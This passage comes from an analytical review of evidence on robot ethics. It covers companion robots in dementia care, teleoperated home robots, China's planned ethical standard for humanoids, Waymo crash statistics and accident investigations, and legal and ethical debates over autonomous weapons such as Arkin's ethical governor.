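None of these trials made the robot's handling of refusal, privacy or deception a main outcome. Moyle and colleagues measured engagement, mood and agitation, and Cacchione and colleagues measured agitation, pain and interaction with the seal. *Social robotics to support older people with dementia*, the plan for a 20-person trial of Paro in an Italian day centre, adds patients' own ratings of their quality of life. These ratings are an improvement, but a patient may rate her life highly even if the robot ignores her refusals.

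Reviews can reinforce the pattern. For example, *Effects of Social Care Robots on Depression and Psychosocial Well-being* used outcome terms such as "depression", "anxiety" and "emotion" to search for studies. That search could easily miss a trial that measured only whether robots respected refusals.

In the Australian trial, residents gave written consent if they were capable of it, and otherwise their next of kin did. An assistant also asked for the resident's verbal assent at every session. Because a person handled refusals before handing over the seal, the trial did not test whether the seal could detect one. The participant chart puts residents who "refused" or were "unavailable" before the sessions began in a single category, so it gives no separate count of refusals. That category contains 13 people from the Paro group, 14 from the toy group and 5 from usual care.

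Such a trial could collect much better evidence at modest cost. The 138 residents with Paro averaged 25.8 sessions each, or about 3,560 sessions. If residents had tried to end only 5% of them early, the researchers would have had about 178 refusals to study. Assistants could have recorded whether a resident pushed the seal away, what the robot did next, and how long she waited for someone to remove it. They could also have asked her what she thought the seal was, then checked whether the residents who thought it was alive were the ones who benefited.

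These omissions partly support the 2021 claim. In elder care, researchers have tested whether robots improve people's mood much more thoroughly than whether robots detect and respect people's wishes. But the lack of tests doesn't show that robots would fail them. Paro is also a poor example of a robot that should reason about ethics, because it makes few decisions that matter and a carer can easily take it away.

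### Staff and workload

One of the strongest arguments for care robots is that they could relieve overworked staff, but trials have seldom shown that they do. Some robots have taken over small jobs, such as answering call lights. Nurses' overall workload fell in very few studies, and many of the robots needed a staff member to operate them.

In Moyle and colleagues' trial, research assistants delivered and collected the seals, so the trial did not show how much work this would be for nursing home staff. If a carer needed five minutes per session to fetch, hand over, collect and clean the seal, three sessions a week for 30 residents would take 7.5 hours of staff time a week. The sessions would save time only if residents then needed less attention, and the staff ratings give no sign of a lasting change in their agitation.

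Economists have found more encouraging evidence by studying nursing homes as businesses. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, by Karen Eggleston, Yong Suk Lee and Toshiaki Iizuka (2021), examined robot adoption in Japan. Because homes that buy robots may also be richer or better managed than those that don't, the economists compared regions that offered larger and smaller robot subsidies. If the subsidies affected staffing only by encouraging homes to buy robots, differences in staffing between these regions would show the effect of the robots.

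The economists found that robots increased the number of care workers and nurses on flexible contracts and made it easier to keep staff. Regular nurses' monthly wages fell, which the economists interpreted as a sign of a lighter burden. That is plausible if nurses worked fewer extra shifts, but those who needed the money might not have welcomed the change. In a 2025 follow-up, the same economists found that robot adoption was associated with less use of physical restraints and fewer pressure ulcers. Restraints directly affect dignity and liberty, so this finding is more relevant to the ethics than most mood scores. However, the association doesn't establish that robots caused either improvement, and "robot" in these studies includes monitoring systems and lifting aids, which are very different from companion robots.

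The Japanese findings are evidence against the fear that robots simply replace carers. They do not show whether residents get more human contact when a home uses robots, because a home can hire more people and still give each resident less of their time. Leineweber and colleagues also mention that most robots cannot detect when they should not interrupt a carer who is helping someone, a problem that staffing figures do not measure.

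### Home robots with remote operators

Most older people live at home, where no nurse is present to remove a robot. Kim (2025) reviewed care robots for this group and called for robots that give practical help with daily life, and for public funding to help buy and maintain them. Companies have begun to offer general-purpose home robots, but these still need human help.

The Californian company Figure tested its humanoid robots in 30 unfamiliar homes, where they tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds. According to Market Business News, Figure says the robots completed the whole task in 56% of trials. Figure's rival 1X advertises a home robot called NEO for $20,000, or $499 a month, with US deliveries due to start in 2026. NEO has basic autonomy, and owners can schedule an expert to supervise it remotely during unfamiliar or complicated tasks. Controlling a robot from a distance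 is called teleoperation.

With error rates like Figure's, remote help could become routine. If a household asked a robot for three chores a day, each with an independent 56% chance of success, and an operator stepped in after every failure, the robot would finish all three without help on only about 18% of days. On the other days, a stranger would look into the home through the robot's cameras. NEO's actual error rate may be higher or lower, and scheduled sessions would at least let the household know when an operator would be watching.

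Teleoperation undermines one of the best privacy arguments for care robots. A woman might prefer a machine to help her undress because a machine has no opinion of her. But if a remote worker is guiding its arms, she is being helped by a person she can't see and may never have met. If she has dementia, she may not realise this and may believe she is alone with a machine, which is a different deception from mistaking a robot for an animal.

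When 1X began taking orders in 2025, Joanna Stern reported in the Wall Street Journal that owners would be able to set areas the robot could not enter and blur people in the operator's view. Both features are sensible, but each limits the care the robot can give. If the bathroom is off limits, the operator cannot use the robot to help someone who has fallen there, and an operator who sees only a blurred figure may not notice that the person is crying. The owner who chooses the settings may be the resident's son, who bought the robot and lives elsewhere. The operator would also see the resident's visitors and paid carers.

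A remote operator could supply the ethical judgement that the robot lacks. A competent person can tell when a woman who says "fine, do it" wants the robot to stop. If operators handle the difficult cases well, the robot may treat people decently with very little ethical capability of its own. Testers would need to record who was in control at each moment, or they would credit the robot with the operator's good judgement.

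### China's planned rules for humanoid robots

China has proposed turning several of these considerations into requirements for manufacturers. On 2 December 2026, its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology announced plans for a mandatory national standard on the ethical design of humanoid robots. *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026), written for the state news agency Xinhua, describes the standard's proposed contents. The last column of this table adds difficulties that would arise in dementia care.

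| Proposed requirement | Difficulty in dementia care |
|---|---|
| The robot indicates that it is a robot for as long as it is switched on | The resident may not understand the signal, or may forget it |
| The user actively confirms before intimate physical contact | She may need washing or lifting but be unable to confirm |
| The robot limits "excessive" emotional companionship and does not induce emotional dependence | Carers and manufacturers may disagree about what is excessive for someone who has no other company |
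| One touch turns off the emotional mode | She may not know the control exists, and someone else could use it against her wishes |
| People give informed consent to data collection, and protection switches on automatically in private settings | Someone else may have to consent, and the robot has to recognise a private setting |

The plan also includes encrypted storage of biometric data, time limits for deleting data, and the permanent erasure of everything on a scrapped robot. An engineer could easily test some of the plan's requirements, such as whether the robot signals that it is a machine. "Excessive" companionship is much harder to test until somebody defines it. Detecting an intimate or private situation is a perception problem that existing benchmarks barely test.

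None of these limits is in force. The ministry invited comments from 3 to 9 December, but only on whether to start work on the standard, according to N1's *Kina uvodi obavezne etičke standarde za humanoidne robote* (2026). Drafting may take 18 months, until about the middle of 2028, and the requirements could change considerably by then. ABC Color's *China prepara límites al "acompañamiento emocional excesivo" de robots humanoides* (2026) lists public bodies, universities and the robot makers UBTech, Unitree and AgiBot among the drafters. The companies know what is technically possible, but they also have an interest in a loose definition of "excessive".

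The planned standard is for humanoids, so a robot seal would presumably fall outside it, even though residents can become attached to a seal too. Separate guidelines from the Ministry of Science and Technology, issued two days earlier, cover research and development of intelligent robots more generally, but they are not a mandatory product standard. Global Times' *China issues ethical guidelines for intelligent robot R&D to promote responsible innovation* reports that they require extra risk assessment and protection for vulnerable groups, including older people, and a way for users to end a relationship with a companion robot. They also forbid developers to optimise for longer use or stronger emotional attachment. Developers and researchers will have to distinguish these from engagement, which Moyle and colleagues counted as a benefit when residents looked at Paro for longer. A resident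 who does so might be enjoying herself or might have become dependent on the seal, and her reaction when someone takes it away would be better evidence than the time she spends looking at it.

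## Crash records and accident investigations in automated driving

The care-robot trials recorded little about what happened when a robot behaved badly, but there are fuller records for driverless cars. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, has required operators of these cars to report crashes. Police, insurers and accident investigators also keep records.

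### Waymo's injury rates

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo publishes a comparison between their crashes and those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. Its percentages imply these approximate counts:

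| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% fewer |

If the figures for human drivers are right, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction in injury crashes is about 79% to 85%. The interval for serious crashes is wider, about 85% to 99%, because there were only three such crashes.

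The human crash rates used for comparison depend on several choices by Waymo's researchers. They took police crash records and mileage from the counties where the cars operate, kept only passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways, and gave more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. They also assumed that 32% of injury crashes never reach police records, which raises the human injury crash rate by nearly half. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed study of the first 56.7 million miles by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, used the same approach. Each choice is reasonable, but Waymo made them and has the most to gain from the result.

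Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so a driver who runs into a stationary Waymo adds to its total. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police records do the same for human drivers. If a Waymo braked oddly and made two other cars collide, Waymo would not count that crash.

### An independent recount

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, checked Waymo's record by a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions of 977 incidents that operators of highly automated cars reported between July 2021 and December 2024. They removed about a quarter, mostly because the incident was not a crash, happened off public roads, or happened while a human was driving the automated car. For each remaining incident, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported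 it to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 22%, since operators had to report even trivial contact.

That left Waymo with 64 driverless crashes in about 50 million miles. The researchers compared Waymo's crash rate with the rate of police-reported crashes among human drivers in the same urban areas. In this table, a ratio of 1 means Waymo and human drivers crashed at the same rate.

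| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate divided by the human rate (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
| Side-on or at an angle | 23 | 0.39 (0.26–0.59) |
| Waymo ran into the car in front | 2 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Another car ran into the Waymo from behind | 13 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| With a pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) |
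| With a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |

The overall reduction of 68% is very unlikely to be due to chance. The figures for pedestrians and cyclists are inconclusive because so few crashes involved them.

The two analyses differ most in their estimates of how often human drivers in San Francisco have injury crashes. Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 per million miles, and the IIHS figure is 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains some of the gap. Much of the rest is probably geographic, because IIHS averaged over the whole urban area, while Waymo gave extra weight to the dense streets where its taxis work. Waymo's weighting seems fairer, but its result depends heavily on that choice. Even against the lower IIHS figure for all four urban areas, 1.49 per million miles, Waymo's current rate of 0.67 would be 55% lower. This comparison is rough because the periods don't match, but it suggests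 that the choice of benchmark affects how large Waymo's advantage is more than whether it has one.

Empty cars also complicate the comparison, because they have nobody inside to hurt. Of the 64 Waymos in the IIHS comparison, 31 were empty. Jang (*Where ADS Crashes Differ*, 2026) estimated that empty cars account for about 42% of the difference between automated and human-driven cars in the share of crashes that injure someone. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes that deploy airbags have fallen by as much as injury crashes. This is a good reply, since it means the cars avoid violent collisions as well as carrying fewer people.

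Insurance records are consistent with both analyses. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims over 25.3 million miles than the general driving population. Compared with newer cars with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%. The insurer Swiss Re led that research in collaboration with Waymo.

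These results all concern one company. Teoh and colleagues also found 50 police-reportable crashes among Cruise's 141 incidents and 10 among Zoox's 53, but could not calculate rates because neither company published the necessary mileage. Jang compared the mix of crash types across all operators, which does not require mileage. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle about once for every eight times another vehicle hit them from behind. For human drivers, the ratio is one to one. These ratios do not measure how often any operator's cars crash.

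### Who bears the remaining risk

Because planners can shift risk between road users, an average reduction could hide a group that is worse off. Waymo's figures give some reassurance:

| Injury crashes involving | Waymo | Expected from human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian | 7 | 93 |
| A cyclist | 9 | 65 |
| A motorcyclist | 8 | 43 |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 88 | 169 |

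Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists are involved in about 13% of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about 20% of those expected from human drivers. The cars therefore do not seem to protect their passengers at the expense of people outside. Rear-end crashes have fallen least and now make up almost half of the total.

The tables do not break down injuries by the victim's age, disability or skin tone. Published detectors miss children more often than adults, and these figures do not show whether children benefit as much from Waymo as other pedestrians. An average also cannot show whether a particular victim would have been safe with a human driver. A fleet that prevents 87 pedestrian injuries may still cause a few that an attentive human driver would have avoided.

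For driving, this is strong evidence against a broad reading of the 2021 claim. One company has put thousands of robots on public streets, and they seem to do much less physical harm per mile than the drivers they replace. Teoh and colleagues add that crashing less often than human drivers, some of whom are drunk or distracted, does not by itself make a car safe. Crash rates also leave out ethical issues that do not lead to a collision.

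### Why deaths are harder to compare

Deaths are rare, even with human drivers. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in about 68 non-fatal injury crashes for every fatal one. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation worked out the consequences in *Driving to Safety* (2016). If fatal events happen at random at a rate of F per mile, the probability of having none in n miles is e^(−Fn). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below F, a fleet with no deaths needs enough miles to bring that probability down to 5%:

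n = −ln(0.05) / F ≈ 3 / F

Kalra and Paddock used the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than that. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to cover the distance. To estimate the death rate to within 20% at the same confidence level, a fleet with the same death rate as human drivers would need about 8.8 billion miles.

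Waymo's 271.3 million miles are close to the first figure, but the formula assumes that nobody has died. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. The Waymo did nothing wrong, but a comparison that ignores fault has to count it. Each fatal crash raises the distance required. The human drivers in the IIHS study were involved in fatal crashes 2.2 times per 100 million miles, and at that rate the requirements would be as follows:

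| Fatal crashes involving the fleet | Miles needed for 95% confidence that its rate is below the human one |
|---|---|
| 0 | 136 million |
| 1 | 215 million |
| 2 | 286 million |
| 3 | 352 million |

Waymo says that it has not yet driven far enough to detect a significant difference in deaths, and it reports them together with serious injuries. At the current mileage, one extra crash could change the conclusion. Waymo drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, so it may be able to show fairly soon that its death rate is lower, but a precise estimate would take another four decades at that pace.

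Waymo's software changes as its cars accumulate miles. The company pools the miles from all its releases, which is normal in vehicle safety research. But a new release can introduce a fault that wasn't in the software when the cars drove the earlier miles.

### Tempe, 2018

Investigations can explain a single crash, which crash rates cannot do. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a modified Volvo with an operator behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends changes, used the car's logs to reconstruct the seconds before the crash.

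| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.6 | The classification switched several times between "vehicle" and "other", then became "bicycle" |
| 1.5 | The software classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, too close to steer around, and a one-second delay began |
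| 0.2 | The delay ended, and the car sounded a warning and began to slow down |
| 0.02 | The operator took hold of the steering wheel |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in plenty of time, but the failure began in the software that interpreted their readings. Whenever the software changed her classification, it discarded the record of her previous movements, which showed that she was crossing the road. It also could not predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk.

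The car's planning software made this worse. Uber had added the one-second delay to stop the car from braking hard at false alarms. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded a warning and slowed gently. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. By a simple calculation, braking at the system's limit from 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced the impact speed to below 20 mph. Uber's rule gave almost no weight to making a collision less severe, although the lower speed could have saved her life.

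Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving, and relied on the operator to intervene in emergencies. The operator had been streaming a television programme on her phone. Uber had earlier cut the number of people in each car from two to one. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. The operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors did not charge the company. Yet people monitor automated systems poorly when they rarely have to intervene, and Uber had made the operator the last protection against faults in its own design.

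### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which braked but ran her over at about 19 mph and stopped. The taxi then began to pull over while she was trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

The software had registered a collision but misclassified it as a side impact, and it no longer detected the woman under the car. Its rule after a side impact was to move out of traffic, which is often sensible but here led to a second injury. A human driver who had just seen someone disappear in front of the bonnet would have known not to move. The fault lay mainly in perception, and tests that end at the moment of impact would have missed it.

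Cruise's handling of disclosure made its position much worse. Employees knew about the dragging by the next morning, but the company's statements to the press described only the first collision, and its initial report to NHTSA left the dragging out. Cruise said it had shown officials the full video, but California's Department of Motor Vehicles disputed this and suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million, then admitted to filing a false report and paid a criminal fine of $500,000. Its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business that December. According to Teoh and colleagues, the Tempe and San Francisco crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down both companies' programmes.

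Operators write the crash descriptions that researchers read, so their wording can affect the statistics. Jang used a language model to extract facts from these descriptions and compared the results with the coded fields in the same reports. According to the fields on where the vehicles made contact, the automated car had run into the other vehicle in 26 crashes. The model identified only 7 of these from the descriptions. Jang attributes the difference to the operators' framing and used the coded fields instead.

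### School buses in Austin

Texas drivers must stop for a school bus that is displaying its red lights and stop sign. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars in Austin sometimes stopped and then drove on while the bus was still loading or unloading. Waymo explained why in a filing to the regulator NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software has a feature that keeps the car from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. A release in August changed how the software predicted what other road users intended, so it sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a bus was in the bus's way and moved the car off.

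The car had detected the bus and begun to yield. Both rules were sensible, but the car wrongly predicted that it was blocking the bus, so the planner gave priority to the wrong rule. The rehabilitation robot's rules had a similar weakness, since their order could lead the robot to show another exercise to a patient in pain. Formal verification might have caught the fault in Waymo's software, but only if the engineers had included the wrong prediction about the bus among the cases they checked.

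Waymo updated the software in November and recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions. But the violations continued. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one on 12 January 2026 that had a different cause. An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, and three human drivers then passed it. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and a fourth driver went by. The assistant answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus, followed by another human driver.

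In this incident, the software stopped the vehicle, flagged its uncertainty and requested help, as a cautious designer would want, but the remote operator gave the wrong answer. Remote operators in elder care could make up for a robot's lack of ethical capability, but here one overruled a robot that was behaving well. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked, because most of the known incidents happened after the update. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, according to *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 2026).

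The school district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads while school buses were running. Waymo refused and said it was confident that its cars performed better around school buses than human drivers. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports that the company pointed to the more than 10,000 violations a year that the district had recorded by human drivers. Waymo had about two dozen at the time. The comparison means little without data on how often each group met a stopped bus. Even if Waymo is right, the children bear the risk, and neither they nor the district agreed to it. Crash rates cannot help decide whether a lower average risk is enough to override such an objection, though a survey or a vote could.

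None of the bus incidents appears in the injury figures, because nobody was hurt. The same is true of the San Francisco power failure in December 2025. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) describes how Waymo's cars froze at unlit traffic signals during the power failure and blocked other vehicles. Human drivers also cope badly with dark junctions, but their mistakes vary, while cars that share software can all fail in the same way at once, which is particularly dangerous if an ambulance has to get through.

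In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica. She had minor injuries. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reports Waymo's account that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her, and that an attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph. If Waymo's model is right, the car reacted very well once the child appeared, but the comparison assumes a human driver would have approached at the same speed. A careful parent who saw children, a crossing guard and a double-parked car might already have slowed to 10 mph. NHTSA is investigating how the car was meant to behave near schools at drop-off time.

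### The ethical black box

The NTSB could reconstruct the Tempe crash to a fraction of a second because the car had logged its software's decisions. In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, proposed that all robots carry a device modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder. It would continuously store timestamped records of the robot's sensor readings, internal decisions and movements, so that investigators could find out what happened and who was responsible. The device would not make ethical judgements itself.

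The most valuable data in a recorder would be the car's internal decisions. Video from Austin shows a car passing a bus, but only a record of the planner's reasons can show that the car moved to get out of the way. A recorder would reveal less about an end-to-end model, which may have no readable reasons to store.

Winfield, Jirotka and colleagues also planned mock investigations of accidents with social robots. In one scenario, a neighbour finds an older woman collapsed on her floor with bruises on her legs. Her assisted-living robot should have called for help but is wandering around the room. The robot may have knocked her over, or she may have fallen for another reason and the robot failed to detect it. Volunteers act out the accident and serve as witnesses, and investigators work from interviews and the recorder's data. Exercises like this can reveal, before a real accident, that the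 recorder omits essential data, such as whether the robot had classified the woman as fallen.

Role-play cannot reproduce the pressure on a company that might lose its licence. Cruise had a detailed record of its crash, and the problem was what it told the authorities. A recorder is therefore much more useful if investigators have a legal right to read it directly. In a home, that right would need limits, because the recorder would also record a person's conversations, visitors and medical care. One solution is to overwrite the data after a short period unless somebody reports an accident. This would work for a fall, but it would erase the evidence if a robot had ignored a resident's refusals for months and nobody had reported it.

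## Case reports of autonomy in weapons

Armed forces also record what their machines do, but they seldom let outsiders read the records. Public evidence about autonomous weapons, the robots whose mistakes can do the most harm, is therefore poor. It comes mostly from wreckage, leaks, manufacturers' claims and a few official reports.

Whether a weapon is autonomous depends on what it can do after someone switches it on. Diplomats in Geneva have worked with a definition in the *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS, a group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems. Under this definition, an autonomous weapon can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks, even if a person chose the type of target beforehand. A drone that a pilot steers by video the whole way does not qualify. Autonomous weapons do not have to use AI, according to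 Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

### The laws of war as design requirements

Anyone who launches an attack must meet three legal tests, whatever the weapon. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions sets them out in detail.

| Test | What the law requires | What an autonomous weapon would need |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Attack only combatants and military objects, never civilians | Perception that can tell them apart |
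| Proportionality | Do not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage | Estimates of both, and a way to compare them |
| Precaution | Do everything feasible to check the target and reduce harm to civilians, and call off the attack if the facts change | Alternatives to choose from, and a way to stop |

A related rule protects fighters who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. A lawful target can therefore become unlawful while the weapon is on its way.

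Proportionality is the hardest test to program because civilian lives and military advantage have no common unit, and the law has no formula for weighing one against the other. Military advantage also depends on facts that a weapon's sensors cannot detect. Destroying a bridge, for example, may matter a great deal the night before an offensive but very little a week later.

These duties bind people and states. The Geneva draft says that the law places no obligations on machines. An engineer can build a weapon that a commander can use lawfully, but the commander must still know enough about its behaviour to predict what it will attack.

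### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, made the best-known attempt to put these laws into software. He proposed the project to the US Army Research Office in 2006, according to Communications of the ACM. Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009), in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, described a prototype that sits between a robot's decision to fire and its weapons:

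1. The perception system labels each possible target, for example as a combatant, and states how certain it is. If the certainty is below a threshold set for the mission, the robot may not fire, although it can move to get a better view.
2. The governor turns sensor readings and map data into statements such as "target within kill zone" or "target near a medical facility".
3. It checks the prohibitions, which come from the laws of war and from the mission's rules of engagement. A single violation blocks the attack.
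4. It checks the obligations. At least one rule must require the attack, or the robot holds its fire.
5. It looks for a weapon and a release point that would destroy the target with an acceptable level of harm to civilians.
6. A final gate either passes the command to the weapon or suppresses it. If a rule has blocked the attack, the governor reports which one.

The fourth step makes holding fire the default, which is sensible because a machine has no life to lose and so has less need to shoot first.

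For proportionality, the operators rate the military necessity of the target from 1 to 5. The researchers invented these limits for the demonstration:

| Military necessity | Most collateral damage allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 or 4 | Medium |
| 5 | High |

The governor then calculates casualties and damage from each weapon's blast radius, but it takes the legal judgement about what is excessive from the table. Nallur doubts that any known ethical governor could make the inference that proportionality requires.

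### Two simulated attacks

Arkin and his colleagues demonstrated the governor on a simulated drone. In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. Its ordinary controller commanded an attack, but the governor blocked it because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. The result was right, but it depended on the location. If the soldiers had been following the coffin along an ordinary road, that prohibition would not have applied, and any protection for civilian mourners would have depended on the damage estimate.

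In the other scenario, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, an apartment building and a parked taxi, and a rule required the drone to attack convoys. The governor rejected release points from which a 500-pound bomb would have damaged the hospital. It then approved one that spared both buildings but might kill whoever was in the taxi.

A lawyer might object that the governor did not consider waiting for the convoy to move away from the taxi. Its published procedure searches over weapons and release points but not times. It also starts with the most effective weapon and tries a smaller one only if the first would do unacceptable damage. The duty of precaution requires someone to consider less harmful options, but this procedure stops at the first acceptable one. A commander who considered a Hellfire missile might well reject it, because the researchers gave it a 20% chance of success against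 a small convoy and gave the bomb 90%.

These simulations showed that software can apply written prohibitions and withhold fire. They did not test perception, because the simulated drone received targets that were already labelled. The researchers call accurate discrimination between targets "a major assumption" of their work. No published trial tested the governor on an armed robot against people trying to deceive it, or compared its decisions with soldiers' decisions in the same situations.

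### Whether machines could behave better than soldiers

Arkin argued that robots could eventually break the laws of war less often than soldiers do, though he did not expect them to be perfectly ethical in battle. A robot does not panic or take revenge for a dead friend. It can risk being destroyed while it checks whether a figure in a doorway is armed, and it might report crimes that soldiers would cover up.

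He had good evidence that human behaviour could be better. In a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. But the survey did not measure how well a robot would do. A machine without anger can still mistake a farmer for a combatant, and every unit running the same software can repeat the error.

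Robots could lower the rate of violations and still increase the total. If they halved the number of violations per attack but made attacking so easy that armies did it three times as often, total violations would rise by half.

Some benefits of autonomy in weapons do not require a machine to make ethical judgements. At a 2022 workshop, Colonel Christopher Korpela of the US Military Academy argued that precise guidance allows smaller explosive charges (Koditschek, Titus and Hamilton, *Report on the ICRA’22 Workshop on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, 2022). He also thought that autonomous machines could take greater risks to get better information. A commander could gain both advantages and still make the decision to fire.

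### Context and surrender

Critics doubt that software can apply the principle of distinction to people. Someone carrying a rifle may not be a combatant, and a fighter may surrender by raising his hands, dropping his weapon or lying still. At the same workshop, the legal scholar Claire Finkelstein asked how robots could make distinctions that humans find difficult. Surrender is also rare, so even a good detector would produce many false alarms. Soldiers could also exploit a weapon known to spare anyone who raised their hands.

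In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of breaking the law. It wants a ban on weapons that can be triggered by a person's presence.

Arkin's procedure covers surrender. If the robot identifies a target as surrendered or wounded, it holds fire and asks friendly forces to take a prisoner. This instruction is correct, but it has no effect unless the perception system recognises the surrender.

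A better reply is to restrict what the weapon may attack. The ICRC would limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A tank is very unlikely to become a civilian vehicle, whereas a bus that carried troops in the morning may be full of commuters by the afternoon. This restriction would greatly reduce the problem but not remove it, because a tank's crew can also surrender and civilians can be standing beside it.

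### Responsibility

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that in a just war, someone can fairly be held responsible for each death. In his view, no one can be when an autonomous weapon chooses its own target. The programmers may have warned that the weapon would sometimes choose badly, and they cannot control its choices once it is in use. The commander who sent it did not choose the target. The machine cannot suffer, so punishing it would mean nothing. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

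The argument is strongest against a weapon whose choices nobody could have predicted, and much weaker against one that behaves predictably within limits. A commander who sends a radar-seeking missile into an area with an airport has acted recklessly, and a court could rule so without deciding whether the missile "chose" the airport's radar. Sparrow's opponents can also point out that armies already hold commanders responsible for some acts of subordinates who make their own decisions.

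Arkin tried to build responsibility into the system. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes a prototype adviser that addresses responsibility before a mission and deals with the consequences of overriding the governor. The governor lets the robot consider firing only while someone has accepted responsibility. This identifies a person to blame, but blame is fair only if that person understood the weapon and could have acted differently. Uber's test driver in Tempe was also formally the last safeguard, in a system whose design faults she had not caused.

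At the 2022 workshop, the philosopher Lisa Miracchi Titus proposed narrowing the dispute by asking how much uncertainty a person in a given role should be allowed to accept. A commander who knows that a weapon mistakes one civilian truck in 200 for a military one can decide whether that risk is tolerable on an empty road or in a town. Without an error rate, she can accept responsibility only formally, because she cannot make that judgment.

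### Dignity

Some critics would object even to a weapon that never broke the law. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, argued in 2013 that a person should decide whether to take a life, because a machine cannot understand what it is taking. On this view, an algorithm that matches someone to a target profile treats that person as an object.

Defenders reply that war offers little of this respect anyway. An artillery crew may kill people they never see, and a victim might reasonably prefer an accurate machine to a frightened teenager with a rifle. Human decisions to kill are often no more dignified than a machine's, but that does not make the difference between them worthless. A soldier can decide not to shoot an enemy who is bathing or asleep, although the law would usually allow it. A machine that follows the law exactly would remove that chance of mercy unless someone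 programmed it to hold back.

The dignity objection applies to weapons that select people as targets, and has little force against weapons that shoot down incoming missiles.

### Libya, 2020

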